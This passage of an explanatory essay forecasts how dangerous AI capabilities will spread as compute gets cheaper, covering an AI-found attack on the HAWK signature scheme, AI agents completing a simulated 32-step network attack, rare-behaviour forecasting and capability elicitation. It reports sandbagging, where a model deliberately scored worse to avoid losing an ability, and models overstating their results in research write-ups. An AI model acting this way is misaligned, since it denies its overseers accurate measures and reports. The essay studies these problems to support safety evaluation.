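The 2048-bit RSA keys in common use are about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896. If usable compute doubled every year, the waiting-time formula would give 35 years. That forecast assumes that nobody finds a much better factoring method, and Rivest's estimate was wrong because it made the same assumption.

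### What the HAWK attack will cost later

In July 2026 an AI system found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, for about $100,000. HAWK was not yet in use, but it was a candidate US standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as Ivezic (2026) recounts in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

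Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work of an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^64. Computers that doubled in speed every year would take 64 years to give an attacker the same advantage.

This demonstration of AI's ability to find such weaknesses was a full-task prototype. The target was a real scheme at full size, and the scheme's designers accepted the result. The table shows what the same work would cost if its price fell 13-fold a year, Roodman and Bye's average for test scores, or fivefold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

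| Date | Price falls 13-fold a year | Price falls fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| July 2027 | $7,700 | $20,000 |
| July 2028 | $590 | $4,000 |
| July 2029 | $46 | $800 |

The price would reach $1,000 in the spring of 2028 at the faster rate and the summer of 2029 at the slower one. A threefold error in the starting price would shift these dates by only five to eight months.

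A bigger uncertainty is how well the $100,000 reflects the cost of finding a weakness. If the model had also spent $100,000 on each of nine other schemes and found nothing, the one success would have cost $1 million. The researcher's time also will not become 13 times cheaper each year. The next weakness may be harder to find, in which case the falling price of the HAWK attack would be a poor guide to the cost of attacking other schemes.

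A government or a large criminal group can already afford $100,000, so its slowdown factor is at most 1 and its wait is zero. The forecasts in the table apply to actors who cannot yet afford that much.

### Network attacks with larger token budgets

One success doesn't show how results change with compute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this for cyberattacks. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a simulated company network on which an attacker has to complete 32 steps. AISI gave seven models different numbers of tokens to work with.

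Performance rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no extra skill. Newer models also did more with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8.

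If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, it would average 15.6 steps with 100 million tokens, 5.8 more than with a tenth of that budget. If each further tenfold increase in tokens added another 5.8 steps, the model would need about 700 times as many tokens, or 70 billion, to average all 32. An attacker needs only one complete run, not an average of 32, but this is still a rough measure of how far the model was from doing the task reliably.

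The full attack came much sooner than that slope implied. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The scaling curve for Opus 4.6 was a good warning that the capability was within reach, but a new model reached it before anyone ran the old one with 700 times as much compute. In Go, too, a new system succeeded before anyone scaled up the programs of 2014 enough to do so.

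AISI's network had no active defenders, so even a complete run falls short of a full-task prototype of an attack on a well-protected company. More tokens might help a model evade defenders, or might only give them more time to notice it. A test on an undefended network can't show which would happen.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. If one query in a million gets dangerous instructions out of the model, a test of ordinary size will probably miss it. Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Their method has four steps:

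1. Take a sample of queries and estimate, for each one, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This can be far below 1%.
2. Pick out the queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Measure how the highest probability increases with the number of queries in the sample.
4. Extend that trend to the number of queries expected after release.

For *n* queries, the highest probability is about e^(−*cn*^(−*a*)), where *c* and *a* are fitted constants. Hu and colleagues' PassUntil formula has the same form, with model size in place of the number of queries.

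Suppose that the worst of 1,000 queries produces a dangerous response once in 100,000 attempts, and that each tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces the negative logarithm of the highest probability by 30%. The worst of 10,000 queries then produces one about once in 3,200 attempts, the worst of 100,000 once in 280, and the worst of a million once in 52. A developer who only counted dangerous responses to the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found none.

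The researchers extended their forecasts to up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used to fit the trend. The behaviours they tested included giving dangerous chemical instructions and attempting to gain power, and most of the forecasts they could check were reasonably close.

The method assumes that later queries resemble the sample. Someone who deliberately searches for a query that works may find one much sooner than the trend predicts. The forecast also applies to only one model, because the next may respond differently to every query. A developer can therefore use it to anticipate risks from a model it is about to release, but not to predict what future models will be able to do.

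### Elicitation and safety margins

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards before a model acquires those capabilities. Each company needs some warning, so it tries to get the best performance it can from the model, a process evaluators call *elicitation*. It may also set its warning threshold below the dangerous level.

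Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) measured progress in *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as if they were additional training compute. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase, with a sixfold safety margin. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) set a goal of testing at least once per sixfold increase. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks, but the original figures show how quickly a margin may run out. If training compute grows fourfold each year and better methods make it six times as effective, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and a sixfold margin lasts less than seven months.

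Users can also exceed the margin without a new model. If evaluators give a model $100 of compute per task and an attacker gives it $1,000, the attacker may already be past a sixfold margin, based on Forethought's estimate of how much extra inference compute helps. Better prompts and tools have a similar effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that most of the improvements they studied helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

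Evaluators could account for falling prices by spending what a capability costs today, rather than what it will cost an attacker later. To learn what someone could do with $5,000 two years from now, they would have to spend $125,000 on the task today if prices fall fivefold a year, or $845,000 if prices fall 13-fold a year. This would be expensive for hundreds of tasks, but it might be reasonable for the few that matter most. Even if the current model fails at that budget, a new method might succeed, or a new model might do things the current one could not do at any price.

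Cryptographers faced the same uncertainty and chose a very large margin. Lenstra and Verheul deliberately underestimated the effort an attack would take. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, a website that applies such rules, lists a key length of 2,236 bits for 2026 under their rule, and 1,569 or 1,855 under Lenstra's later update. A 2,236-bit key takes more than 35 billion times as much work to break as the 896-bit record. With that margin, a 13-year error in the forecast does no harm. Longer keys only slightly slow the systems that use them, but an AI company that wants a comparable margin has to hold back models it could sell.

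### From the largest spenders to everyone else

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown examine what happens after the first expensive success. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to build a model of a given ability. Large developers stay ahead because they use the same methods on far more compute, and so reach still higher levels of ability. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest spenders to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before everyone else gets access to them.

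If these forecasts are right, the largest developers' tests can provide early warning to everyone else, and defenders will have time to prepare before the capability spreads. For example, an AI company that finds its model can break into common software could help repair that software before other models can do the same.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to catch up with the best closed models after a short delay. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they were about a year behind. In 2025, using a broader index of capability, it put the average gap at about three months. It also found that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best ones from six to twelve months earlier. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. If those gaps applied to the ability used to find the HAWK attack, models outside any company's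 control would have it between the autumn of 2026 and the summer of 2027.

That estimate could be too early, because the gaps come from general tests and open models may be further behind on unusual, difficult work. It could also mislead defenders in the other direction, because these measurements start when a company releases a model. If the company had the capability internally for six months before release and told nobody, outsiders lost that much warning.

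In cryptography, the largest spender may be an intelligence agency that publishes nothing. Lenstra and Verheul tell a story about Mike Wiener, who in 1993 presented a design for a $1 million machine that could break the standard cipher of the day in 3.5 hours. Someone later offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85% of the price. A post in the mailing-list thread *2048-bit RSA keys* argues that secret organisations have probably built hardware for breaking RSA at least as good as any published design. Outsiders can't check this, so a public demonstration shows only that a capability existed by that date, and it may have existed earlier in secret.

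### Can AI systems do AI research yet?

Companies and governments watch for automated AI research in particular, because it could speed up progress on every other capability. Two studies from 2026 tested it on work that people had already done but the models had not seen.

Epoch AI describes the first in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

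In the second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

These are weak early versions of an AI researcher, because neither produced work of the required standard. A forecaster therefore needs a scaling curve, and the single score of 15% is only one point on it. If each tenfold increase in spending added another 15 percentage points, matching the human method would take about 460,000 times as much money, but if each tenfold increase doubled the score, it would take about 550 times as much. Epoch AI could find out which is closer by running the same models with a tenth of the budget and with ten times as much.

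Parts of the work are closer to a full-task prototype. Agents that can already do the engineering for a study may be slow or expensive, and cheaper compute would fix that. People could then supply the ideas, judge the results, and get much more done. Unlike the other test, the Epoch AI test has an objective measure of success, since anyone can train a model with the new method and see how well it performs. But trying a thousand ideas takes a thousand training runs. Open-ended research lacks even that expensive check, so an expert has to read the result.

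### What a larger budget cannot find

Evaluators have the same difficulty with some of the most worrying capabilities. A computer can check whether a model broke into a test network, but not whether a plan would persuade a minister to change a policy or whether biological instructions would work for a beginner. Testing these properly takes people, time and in some cases experiments that nobody should do. Evaluators therefore rely on substitutes, such as exam questions about laboratory work. Repeated attempts then give a scaling curve for the substitute, which may be a poor guide to the capability itself.

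A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on arithmetic after reading that a high score would cause its developers to remove its mathematical ability. If a model deliberately fails every time, the repeated-sampling formula can't detect it, because 10,000 deliberate failures look the same as 10,000 failures by a model that lacks the ability. Evaluators would then conclude that there is no slow prototype, even though the model may already be able to do the task quickly.

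Evaluators can partly remedy this by training the model on the task. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Training on a few good examples was often enough, but someone has to supply those examples, which is difficult for a task that no person can do. Another limitation is that the locked models had learned to imitate a weaker model and weren't trying to resist the training.

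Deceptiveness raises a different problem because it is a disposition, not a task. A bin-picking program that takes an hour will take a few seconds on a faster machine, but it makes no sense to say that a model is deceptive but too slow. Its deceptiveness is the share of opportunities in which it deceives people, and that depends on its training. More compute can make the deception more skilful or give the model more opportunities, but it need not change that share.

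Jones and colleagues' method can help account for the number of opportunities a model has to act harmfully. If a model takes some harmful action once in ten million conversations, and people have a billion conversations with it a day, it takes that action about 100 times a day. The method can estimate this frequency from a much smaller sample, provided that the model behaves the same way when tested. A model that can recognise a test might behave differently, and more sampling within the test would not reveal the difference.

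### A low risk that depends on what models cannot do

In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR reviewed this claim in October and, as its best guess, agreed. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

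So the judgement rested largely on the lack of a working prototype. This can be a strong argument about a model that already exists, because its intentions matter much less if it can't carry out a catastrophic plan with any budget it is likely to get. The failures on AI research support that argument for the models tested, at the amounts the testers spent.

The argument is much weaker as a forecast of the next model. Whether a capability has to appear in slow form first is still in dispute, and Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's network attack only two months after the release of Opus 4.6, which had not completed it. A company that relies on its models' limited capabilities has to repeat the tests for each new model, including those it uses only internally. It also needs safeguards that would still work if a model succeeded at a test, and METR's review gives little reason to think Anthropic's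 safeguards were ready in July.
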